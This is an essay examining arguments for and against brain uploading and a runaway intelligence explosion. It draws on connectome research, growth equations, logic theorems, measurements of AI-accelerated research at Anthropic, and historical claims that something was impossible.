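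The physicist Richard Jones argues in *Your mind will not be uploaded* that a true simulation of a brain would have to include its molecules. He compares the brain with the processor in a phone. No two processors are alike atom by atom, yet engineers can predict exactly what each will compute, because they design the circuits so that small physical differences don't affect the result. Software for one processor can therefore run on another. Nobody designed the brain, so there's no reason to expect its hardware and software to be cleanly separated. Learning, for instance, physically rebuilds the connections that do the learning.

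Jones traces this back to the earliest forms of life. An amoeba has no neurons, but it finds food and avoids poisons with proteins that change shape when particular chemicals bind to them. Neurons inherited this machinery, and Jones concludes that the molecule is the basic unit of information processing in living things. If so, a wiring diagram would leave out most of what the brain does.

Jones's argument is an argument from ignorance about which details matter. Jones is right that the brain had no designer to guarantee that an emulation can leave out some level of detail, but that doesn't show that every level matters. Evolution favoured brains that tolerate small differences, since an animal whose behaviour depended on the exact position of each molecule wouldn't survive a change in temperature.

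Jones also emphasises that water molecules constantly jostle every protein in the brain, which makes its workings random. That seems to help the case for emulation. A brain can't store a memory in anything that heat scrambles within a millisecond, so an emulation needs the right amount of noise but doesn't have to reproduce each random movement.

An essay in The New Atlantis about IBM's 2009 simulation of a "cat-scale" brain argues that small errors in modelling each neuron might cancel out, or might add up to wild differences in behaviour, as happens when a processor makes rare but regular mistakes. A physicist replied in the comments that neurons are too noisy for exactness to matter. That answers the worry about random errors, but not about systematic ones. For example, if a model made every inhibitory synapse slightly too weak, the emulated brain might have a seizure.

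Jones is firm that nobody alive today will be uploaded, because the scan and the computing power are both too far off. He suggests only "very tentatively" that uploading might be impossible in principle. That suggestion requires Aaronson's freebits to exist and to affect the forces between molecules in the brain.

### Miller on complexity

Miller's argument, which first appeared in the New York Times, is partly about how long it would take to map a brain. In 2015 the best wiring diagram of mammalian brain tissue covered 1,700 synapses, and his "wild guess" was that a complete human one would take centuries. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that Miller had described the size of the problem without considering how fast the technology was improving.

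Marcus has been right so far. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with 523 million synapses, about 300,000 times as many. Another 300,000-fold increase would reach 160 trillion, roughly the number in the human neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. A second increase that large isn't guaranteed, but the guess of centuries now looks much less safe.

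The cost is still enormous. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty of today's fastest electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in about four years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so imaging one in the same time would take 48,000 microscopes, at $500,000 to $10 million each. Checking the computer's tracing of the neurons could cost even more. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion for a mouse. At the same cost per neuron, a human brain would come to between $9 trillion and $26 trillion.

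Better software is reducing the human work needed to trace neurons. In 2018, people took an average of 11.2 hours to trace one neuron in a fruit fly's brain. At that rate, tracing the whole brain would have taken nearly 800 years of full-time work. The project that finished the job took 33 years of full-time work.

The rest of Miller's argument is about missing knowledge. The strength of a synapse changes within thousandths of a second as signals arrive, and over years as a person learns. He compares a wiring diagram that gives each connection one fixed strength to a description of air traffic that gives only the average number of flights between each pair of airports. To emulate a person, scientists would need to know how each synapse will change. They might be able to work this out from the synapse's size and proteins, but they don't yet know how.

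### Myers and the exactness of a copy

Myers thinks complexity is only part of the problem. Two people's brains are equally complex and have much the same parts, but uploading Myers would be no use to him if the result was somebody else. He thinks the copy must be accurate down to individual molecules and the concentration of ions in tiny compartments. Technicians would have to freeze the brain in an instant, record everything and then restart it all at once, which he thinks would run into physical limits on how precisely anyone can handle molecules.

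If uploading needed that much precision, it would probably be impossible in practice. But a computer model doesn't require anyone to put molecules in place, and Myers gives no evidence that the precision is necessary. One of his readers proposed a more reasonable standard, that the copy need only be as close to you as you were this morning to the person who fell asleep last night.

Myers answered that your brain was just as intricate last night as it is this morning, whereas a scan would introduce errors everywhere. Even a fairly accurate copy, he wrote, might resemble you after an electric shock, a fall from a building and a hammer blow to the head. He has a point, because sleep leaves intact whatever stores your memories, and a scanner might damage it. The reader's standard shows that a copy can be wrong about anything that changes overnight without changing the person, but it doesn't show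 that a scan would be good enough.

An emulation seems able to leave out quite a lot. During some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient to about 18°C and stop the blood flow for up to half an hour. The brain's electrical activity ceases, yet most patients wake up with their memories and personality. An emulation therefore doesn't need a record of the electrical activity at the moment of the scan, though Jones and Myers both list that activity among the things a dead brain has lost. The brain also replaces most of its proteins within weeks. In 2015 Alessio Attardo and colleagues found that in the mouse hippocampus, an area important for memory, the tiny bumps that carry most excitatory synapses last only one or two weeks on average. Memories that last longer must survive the loss of many individual synapses, or be stored somewhere else.

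The surgery argument applies to methods that scan a dead brain. Reading every synapse in a living brain is much harder, because physics limits the imaging methods. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Magnetic resonance imaging reaches the whole brain, but Jones puts its resolution nearer to millimetres than nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it infeasible to record every neuron in a living mouse with any foreseeable technology. They see no such limit for preserved tissue, which technicians can slice, swell to several times its size and photograph for as long as they like.

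### Worms and flies

The worm *C. elegans* is a millimetre long and has 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but by late 2025 nobody had built an emulation that did everything the worm does. One of the best models, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 of the neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it moves in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical. It doesn't learn, and its makers had to adjust the synapses until the model's activity resembled a real worm's.

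A 2023 experiment helps explain the slow progress. Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to switch on single neurons in living worms and measured the effect on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the routes predicted from the wiring diagram, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't connected to. This is good evidence for Miller's and Jones's claim that wiring isn't enough. The worm may be unrepresentative, though, since most of its neurons send graded signals rather than the sharp pulses that human neurons use.

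Worms' wiring also varies more than biologists expected. Two worms of the same age can differ in 40% to 50% of their synaptic connections, yet both behave normally. Many details of the wiring must therefore be unimportant for normal behavior, though they could still matter to what makes each worm an individual.

Emulation has gone better with the fruit fly. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a very simple working model. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives, with the total fading over time, and fires if the total crosses a threshold. The diagram supplies the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, and each neuron's predicted chemical type determines whether it excites or inhibits the others.

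Shiu's team adjusted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, and used the same value throughout the brain. They chose it so that strong signals from the sugar sensors would make a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model then matched 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming. For example, it predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, and experiments on real flies confirmed this.

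It's surprising that such a crude model works at all if the molecule is the basic unit of the brain's computing. But the tests mainly covered which neurons respond to a stimulus and which simple movement follows. The model leaves out learning and most of the chemicals that alter a brain's state, and its neurons are silent until stimulated. It was also compared with flies other than the one that supplied its wiring. Even genetically identical flies have individual habits that last for days, such as a preference for turning left. Reproducing the original fly's habits would be a small version of what uploading requires.

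### Mice and people

The MICrONS project recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse as it watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same piece of brain. The piece makes up about 0.2% of the brain's volume and contains some 120,000 neurons. Researchers can use the data to test whether a neuron's shape and connections reveal how it behaves. They would need to infer behaviour this way to emulate a brain that nobody had recorded in life. The tracing is far from finished. By January 2025, people had corrected the traces of just over 1,700 of the long fibres that carry signals out of neurons.

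The largest comparable map of a human brain, published in 2024, also covers about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. The images take up 1.4 petabytes. The map contains around 16,000 neurons, of which only 104 had been fully checked when it was published.

Computers can already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. Wenlian Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on a cluster of graphics processors. But no existing scan could supply the individual connections, so the model isn't a copy of anyone's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that data, rather than hardware or algorithms, is now the main bottleneck. They think faithful emulation of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, is increasingly plausible, perhaps within a decade and for a few hundred million dollars. They estimate that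 fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

Predictions of when a human brain will be emulated vary widely. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "a matter of when, not if", and likely a few decades away. The 312 neuroscientists surveyed in 2025 by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues were more cautious, with median estimates of 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. About 70% agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the connections between neurons and the strengths of their synapses, but there was no consensus on which finer details matter. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that a preserved brain could in theory contain enough information for a successful emulation.

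## Is runaway self-improvement ruled out?

A perfect emulation of a brain would be no cleverer than the person it came from. A Singularity requires machines to keep designing machines better than themselves.

I. J. Good argued that machines would keep designing better machines, because a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task also outdoes them at designing machines. Since people designed that machine, it can design a better one, and its successor can do the same.

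Chalmers turned this into an argument with separate premises:

1. There will be machines at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If so, there will soon be machines more intelligent than any human.
3. If so, there will soon be superintelligence.

Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, though he allows centuries for the first premise. Each premise is also conditional on there being no defeaters, such as a decision to stop. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If every company agreed, the Singularity might never come, but that would not refute Chalmers's argument, which concerns what machines could do if nobody stopped them.

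The weakness in Good's argument is that it shows each machine can improve on the last, but not by how much. Chalmers considers a case where the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is then better than its maker, yet the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

### When does growth run away?

A simple equation separates the possibilities:

dI/dt = kIᵖ

Here I is the intelligence of the best machines, dI/dt is how fast it grows, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent p measures how strongly more intelligent designers speed up further progress. If I starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, the results are:

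| p | Time for the first doubling | Time for the sixth doubling | Level after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 10 months | 4.7 years | 36 |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 6 months | 6 days | none, because I is infinite after one year |

When p is below 1, intelligence keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. When p is exactly 1, it grows exponentially, like compound interest. When p is above 1, it becomes infinite on a definite date.

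The equation requires a scale on which one machine can be twice as intelligent as another. Chalmers also assumes some scale of intelligence, and grants that critics may question it. The choice of scale matters because growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on a logarithmic one.

Speed is easier to measure than intelligence. Ray Solomonoff described a speed explosion in 1985. In the usual version, successive doublings of chip speed take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years. Here p = 2, because doubling the designers' speed also doubles the annual percentage growth in speed.

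### Where the doublings stop

Suppose the series starts with a one-kilogram machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, about as many as the first "exascale" supercomputers, which weigh hundreds of tonnes. Lloyd's limit for a kilogram is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, and

log₂(5.4 × 10⁵⁰ / 10¹⁸) ≈ 109.

So the machine can double its speed about 109 times. A computer with the mass of the Earth would gain only another 82 doublings, and its parts would take longer to communicate.

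The series would break down well before that. By the 59th doubling, designers would have to finish a new generation in less time than light takes to cross ten centimetres. Manufacturing would stop it even sooner, because a modern chip takes roughly three months to make and the fifth doubling allows only six and a half weeks for the whole process. Better software could continue the speed-up for a while, since nobody has to manufacture it.

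Known physics therefore forbids the literal Singularity but leaves a great deal of room for the moderate one. Multiplying speed by 5 × 10³² would take about 109 doublings. In one of Chalmers's examples, each doubling of speed comes with a 10% gain in intelligence, so 109 doublings would multiply intelligence by about 32,000, though it is unclear whether such a number means anything.

The inputs to AI are already growing quickly without runaway self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. The product, rounded down, is a tenfold yearly increase in what they call effective compute, or ten-billion-fold over a decade. They don't know whether this would make AI's capabilities grow exponentially or only linearly.

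They also expect any runaway growth to flatten into an S-shaped curve long before it reaches infinity, because finite systems run into friction. Geometry eventually guarantees this, since even machines spreading at the speed of light could reach an amount of matter that grows only as the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential. But an S-curve can flatten just above human level or far beyond it, and its early shape doesn't show which.

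### Conditions that exclude infinity

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, work out when growth can and can't reach infinity. If intelligence grows at a rate of at least kIᵖ, with p above 1, it becomes infinite within a time of

I₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1))

where I₀ is its starting level. With p = 2 and the other values used in the table, this is one year. If p is 1 or less and k has a ceiling, intelligence is finite at every date.

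Their more general test adds up the time that each step takes. If a machine at level I can improve at a rate of at most F(I), a small improvement dI takes at least dI/F(I). The climb from I₀ to infinity therefore takes at least

∫ dI / F(I)

and if this integral is infinite, a literal Singularity can't happen. A cap on electrical power is enough to make it infinite, provided that the cap also puts a fixed ceiling on F.

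Intelligence can grow extremely fast without ever becoming infinite. Suppose that p = 1 and investors keep building data centres, so that k starts at 1 and doubles every year. Intelligence stays finite, but after three years it is 24,000 times its starting level. With k fixed at 1, it would be only 20 times.

To relate p to things companies can record, Jafari and colleagues assume that each gain in capability is proportional to

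C^α D^β η^γ

where C is computing power, D is the amount of data and η is the efficiency of the algorithms. They conclude that a runaway requires α + γ > 1. That is right if computing power and efficiency grow in proportion to capability while data doesn't. If machines could also produce useful data in that proportion, β would count too, which makes a runaway easier.

A more basic problem is that capability can't become infinite on their preferred scale, whatever the value of p. The scale measures how far a model's error on a fixed set of tests has fallen towards the lowest achievable value. If the error on every test starts at twice the minimum, the score can rise by at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

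### Can a program vouch for its successor?

Some critics argue on logical grounds that a program can't safely keep improving itself if it can't be sure that each new version is better.

Henry Gordon Rice proved the broadest relevant theorem in 1953. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has a given property of behavior, such as never deleting a file, if some programs have that property and others lack it. If a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file, it could also be used to tell whether any program Q that deletes no files eventually stops. A new program could run Q and then delete a file, so it would delete a file exactly when Q stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

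Rice's theorem holds however much computing power is available, but it applies only to a checker that must handle every program. A designer has to check only the program it intends to build, and can write that program so that it is easy to check. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that the 8,700-line core of an operating system meets its specification.

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 creates a subtler difficulty. Suppose a program acts only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe, and it is designing a cleverer successor that will follow the same rule. The program can't predict everything the successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee that if T proves an action is safe, the action is safe. Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T already proves P. The program can therefore rely on its successor's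 proofs only for actions it could already prove safe itself, so it gains nothing from the successor's greater intelligence.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is "0 = 1". A system T that proved "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would in effect prove its own consistency, and by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this difficulty for self-modifying AI in 2013. One way around it is to give the successor a slightly weaker system, which the original program can show to be trustworthy. The system then gets weaker with every generation, but the moderate Singularity needs only finitely many generations, so people can make the first system strong enough in advance. They start with T, add the assumption that T is consistent, then add the assumption that the resulting system is consistent, and so on. A program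 that starts with a hundred such assumptions can approve a hundred generations, at least for simple guarantees such as "this program never deletes a file".

Most designers don't ask for proof. Engineers have improved computers for eighty years without proving that each new one is better, and companies test AI models to decide whether to release them. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, tries out changes and keeps the versions that do well. It raised its score on a set of programming problems from 20% to 50% by rewriting the software around a language model, though not the model itself. Tests can miss mistakes that a proof would catch, so improving by testing may be dangerous, but logic doesn't forbid it.

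### Learning from its own output

Hector Zenil argued in 2026 that a model that repeatedly trains on its own output must degenerate if the share of fresh outside data shrinks towards zero.

A toy model shows part of the reason. Suppose a program writes a text of N words, then learns its word frequencies from that text alone and writes another. A word that makes up one in N of the original has a 37% chance of not appearing in the next text, however large N is. Once it disappears, it never comes back. Variety also falls overall. The probability that two randomly chosen words differ shrinks on average by a factor of

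1 − 1/N

in each generation. With N = 1,000, less than 1% of it remains after 5,000 generations.

Real language models also degrade this way. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, each on text generated by the one before. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

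This depends on throwing the old data away. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that models don't collapse if each generation's output is an addition to the original data. In a simple statistical model that they could solve exactly, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate instead, the error never exceeds

1 + ¼ + ⅑ + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

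times its value in the first generation. That prevents decline, but it doesn't produce improvement.

To improve, a system needs some way to tell good output from bad. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, became stronger than the best existing chess program by playing only against itself. It used no human games, but the rules of chess determined who had won. Mathematics offers a similar check, because proof-checking software can accept or reject a proof without human judgment. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. A model can train on proofs checked this way without drifting from the truth, so Zenil's condition excludes much less than it first seems to. Zenil thinks systems might also escape the limit by adding symbolic methods that search for the rules behind their data.

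*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that self-training works where a machine can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics, and gets worse results where it can't. It cites an earlier finding that language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. A study of nine models doing literary translation found that revising a draft improved its style much more reliably than its faithfulness to the original.

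Nearly all the papers in the survey measure improvement against a fixed outside standard. Chen and colleagues contrast this with open-ended self-improvement, in which a system also changes the standard by which it judges itself. Current evidence gives little support for the open-ended kind. But a company that wants a more capable model can use outside tests, paying customers and laboratory experiments, so Good's argument doesn't require a machine that improves without outside feedback.

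### Diminishing returns

In 2024, the philosopher David Thorstad made one of the most detailed cases against an intelligence explosion. He argued that its supporters assume fast growth will last for a very long time and haven't given enough evidence for such a strong claim. One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this for computer chips in 2020. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. That is expensive for companies that have to hire people, but the effort rose by only 14% with each of the 21 or so doublings in that period.

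Now suppose the researchers are programs, and each doubling of the chips doubles the research they can do. The programs can then supply 100% more research effort when the next doubling needs only 14% more. In the growth equation, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas lowers p only from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives a runaway. This generously assumes that only research effort matters, but it shows that diminishing returns alone don't prevent an explosion.

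Other fields look worse. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that each doubling of productivity across the whole US economy requires nearly nine times the research effort. If AI research were like that, the same calculation would give a p of about −1, and progress would slow even as the researchers improved. Nobody knows which figure is the better guide to AI.

François Chollet, a software engineer known for his intelligence tests for AI, reached a similar conclusion in a 2017 essay. He pointed out that science already improves itself by producing better instruments, computers and methods. Scientists' numbers and resources have grown exponentially, but in his view progress has been roughly linear. He also argued that a brain can't become much more capable on its own, because its intelligence depends on its surroundings and the culture it learns from.

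Whether scientific progress has been linear depends on how one measures it, and Chollet relied on judgement. Science has also never had the loop that Good describes. Better science has given scientists better tools, but it hasn't let them quickly make many copies of a good scientist. Chollet's point about surroundings is stronger, because a machine that needs results from the physical world will have to wait for them.

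### Bottlenecks

Economists worry more about the parts of the work that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a share f of a job s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If one part of a job takes 90% of the time, making that part a hundred times as fast speeds up the whole job by a factor of 9.2, and even infinite speed gives only 10. A reader applies this reasoning to AI research in a comment on Kwa's post *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. If researchers spend half their time on essential tasks other than coding, faster coding can at most double their output.

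In a 2017 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones concluded that growth may be limited less by what people do well than by what is essential and hard to improve. But the paper also contains models in which machines take over every task and output becomes infinite in finite time. Such a bottleneck limits growth only as long as machines can't do that part of the work. In AI research, the bottlenecks most likely to last are the steps that need chips and electricity. Testing a new training method usually means training a model with it, and faster thinking doesn't reduce the amount of computing that takes.

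### Is there anything left to improve?

Deutsch doubts the Singularity for a different reason, though he is sure that artificial general intelligence is possible. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He compares this to the universality of computers. Once a machine can run any program, no other machine can compute more functions, though another may be faster or have more memory. A machine with general intelligence would likewise be universal from the start. Its designers could give it more speed and memory, but beyond that it could improve only its knowledge, by guessing and criticising as people do.

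If Deutsch is right, superintelligence in Chalmers's sense can't exist, since no mind could be as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a mouse's. But his claim is a conjecture about minds, and he doesn't derive it from physics. Even if the claim is true, the comparison with computers suggests it would make little practical difference. A 1950s computer with unlimited storage could in principle run today's language models, but it would take more than a lifetime to produce a sentence.

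Speed alone could have much the same effect as a Singularity. A mind that ran a thousand times as fast as a person's would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence, but anyone competing with such a machine would hardly notice whether it was faster or more intelligent.

### The measurements at Anthropic

Until recently, this debate had to rely on analogies with chips and economies. In 2026, outside researchers measured whether AI was speeding up AI development.

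METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR drew on test scores for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

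The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but Lorica notes that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

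Much of the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of this question too. Outsiders therefore can't check the part that matters most to the economists' objection.

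In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR researchers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

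Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

- Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress and only they have sped up, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two-thirds, the figure is 2.5.
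- Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms grows as the square root of labour, so a speed-up of two to three times needs four to nine times the labour.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for this, she arrives at roughly ten times the labour.

Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelve. The agreement is only limited support, because people estimating how much AI helps them may count extra tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. The square root is also an assumption. But if Cotra is roughly right, the result supports both sides, because AI is helping enormously and bottlenecks are already offsetting most of that help.

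One doubling of the pace doesn't reveal the value of p. Call the progress that Anthropic used to make in a year one unit, so that it has just made two units in a year. There are several ways this could continue:

- The pace stays at two units a year. After four more years the total is 8 more units.
- The pace doubles every year. Four more years then bring 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 60 units.
- The pace doubles after every two units. The next two take six months, the two after that three months, and progress would become infinite within a year if nothing intervened.

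All three fit the past year equally well. Cotra warns that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, but the pace would have to double again, in less time than before, before anyone could treat that acceleration as a trend.

A new kind of model can also make progress suddenly faster without any self-improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well straight lines, hyperbolic curves (which reach infinity at a finite date) and other curves fit four measures of capability. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. If no more inventions of this kind follow, growth settles at a new rate.

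Researchers draw very different conclusions from the same facts. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports from an expert workshop that some observers see the automation of AI research as the start of a rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### Can AI choose the right experiments?

AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. According to the company's own account, which Chen and colleagues cite, the remaining difficulty is deciding which research problems matter. If only humans can do that, it could hold everything else back.

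*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of self-improvement, a model's research judgement. The model received a research problem, designed an experiment, studied the results and designed the next one. A separate program wrote all the code, so that good programming wasn't mistaken for good judgement. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on a high-end chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts attempted the eight tasks, with at least two on each. The standard for each task was the best expert attempt.

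The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Because there were so few tasks, this estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled every three months, compared with every 14 months before.

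The scores themselves show no such change. The leading models' final performance has kept doubling every 14.6 months. Both findings can be true, because an expert's progress slows towards the end of a run. Suppose an expert scores 50 after 20 hours and 55 after 40. A model that scores 55 after 20 hours is twice as efficient but only five points ahead at that point. Efficiency is the more relevant measure if computing power for experiments is the bottleneck, since doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. But a sudden change that appears in only one of the two measures is weak evidence of runaway self-improvement.

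Sherburn also gives the model its problem, so the test doesn't measure the ability to choose one. Models have done less well at choosing. Anthropic researchers tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking them to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Models agreed with the researchers about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another researcher would agree about 77% of the time.

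Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six language models read the scientific literature up to 2025 and propose what to do next, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but did much worse at suggesting concrete approaches. Both tests, however, treat human choices as the right answer, so a model with better ideas than the researchers would also score badly. The only way to tell whether its ideas were better would be to run its experiments.

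## How have earlier claims of impossibility fared?

People who think strong AI is possible often remind its critics of experts who called something impossible shortly before somebody did it. Many of these stories are true, but they lump together claims made for very different reasons. Some experts were applying a tested law, while others just couldn't see how it could be done.

### Claims that rested on a law

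On 3 May 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris voted to stop examining perpetual-motion machines and attempts to square the circle, which means using only a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie* (Jacob, 2005) reports that the Academy had received more than three hundred papers on squaring the circle since 1686. The paper that prompted the vote came from a valet of the Duke of Orléans, who calculated π as 256/81 after defining the square root of a number as one eighth of it.

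In 1775, the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for squaring the circle and for perpetual motion machines. Nobody proved that squaring the circle was impossible until Ferdinand Lindemann did in 1882. The case against perpetual motion was also incomplete. The Academy argued that a force can't produce an effect greater than its cause, but physicists did not establish the general law of conservation of energy until the 1840s. Both judgments have held for two and a half centuries.

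Conservation of energy also survived a serious challenge from within physics. In some radioactive decays, the electrons came out with less energy than the nucleus had lost, and around 1930 Niels Bohr was ready to give up the law for such cases. Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle carried off the rest. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956.

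Neutrinos later seemed to break a different law. In September 2011 the OPERA team reported that neutrinos had travelled the 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy about 60 nanoseconds faster than light would have, a lead of 18 metres. The team had spent months looking for a mistake, and they asked other physicists to help find one. In November they repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and got nearly the same result.

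Some earlier evidence counted against the result. In 1987, neutrinos and light from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away had reached Earth within hours of each other. At the speed OPERA reported, the neutrinos would have arrived about four years before the light. But the 1987 neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so the comparison wasn't conclusive.

In early 2012 the team found that a loose fibre-optic cable had delayed the signal to the detector's clock by about 73 nanoseconds, which made the neutrinos seem early. A second fault had offset about 15 nanoseconds of this error. The November repeat used the same cable, so it couldn't expose the problem. The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011) gives an arrival time consistent with the speed of light. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012) repeated the measurement with new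 data and again found no sign that neutrinos travel faster than light.

A tested law can still lead to a false claim of impossibility if somebody combines it with a wrong assumption. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the law of heat conduction to work out how long the Earth had been cooling. If the planet began at a uniform temperature T above that of its surface, its age is

t = T² / (πκG²)

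where κ measures how readily heat spreads through rock and G is how fast the temperature now rises with depth. With T at about 3,900°C and G at 36°C per kilometre, the answer is a little under 100 million years. Kelvin allowed for anything from 20 to 400 million, and he used the result against geologists and biologists who wanted more time.

The Earth is 4.5 billion years old. The law of conduction was correct, but Kelvin had wrongly assumed that heat moves through the Earth only by conduction. Hot rock deep inside also flows very slowly and carries heat towards the surface. Kelvin's former assistant John Perry pointed out in 1895 that if heat moved more easily through the interior, the Earth could be billions of years old.

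### Claims that rested on not seeing how

In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote of the stars that "we shall never be able by any means to study their chemical composition", as translated in AIP's *Comte's Bad Prediction*. He reasoned that people can only look at stars, and assumed that looking could reveal their shapes, sizes and movements but not what they are made of.

The first half of Comte's reasoning was nearly right, since astronomers still learn most of what they know about stars from their light. But Joseph Fraunhofer had already mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight. In 1859, two years after Comte died, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element has its own pattern of lines. By 1864, William Huggins and William Miller had identified elements in several bright stars.

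The astronomer Simon Newcomb's case against aircraft looked much more like physics. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he concluded that a flying machine able to carry even one person "requires the discovery of some new metal or some new force". According to Todayinsci, a collection of science quotations, he published a second article in a New York magazine on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew.

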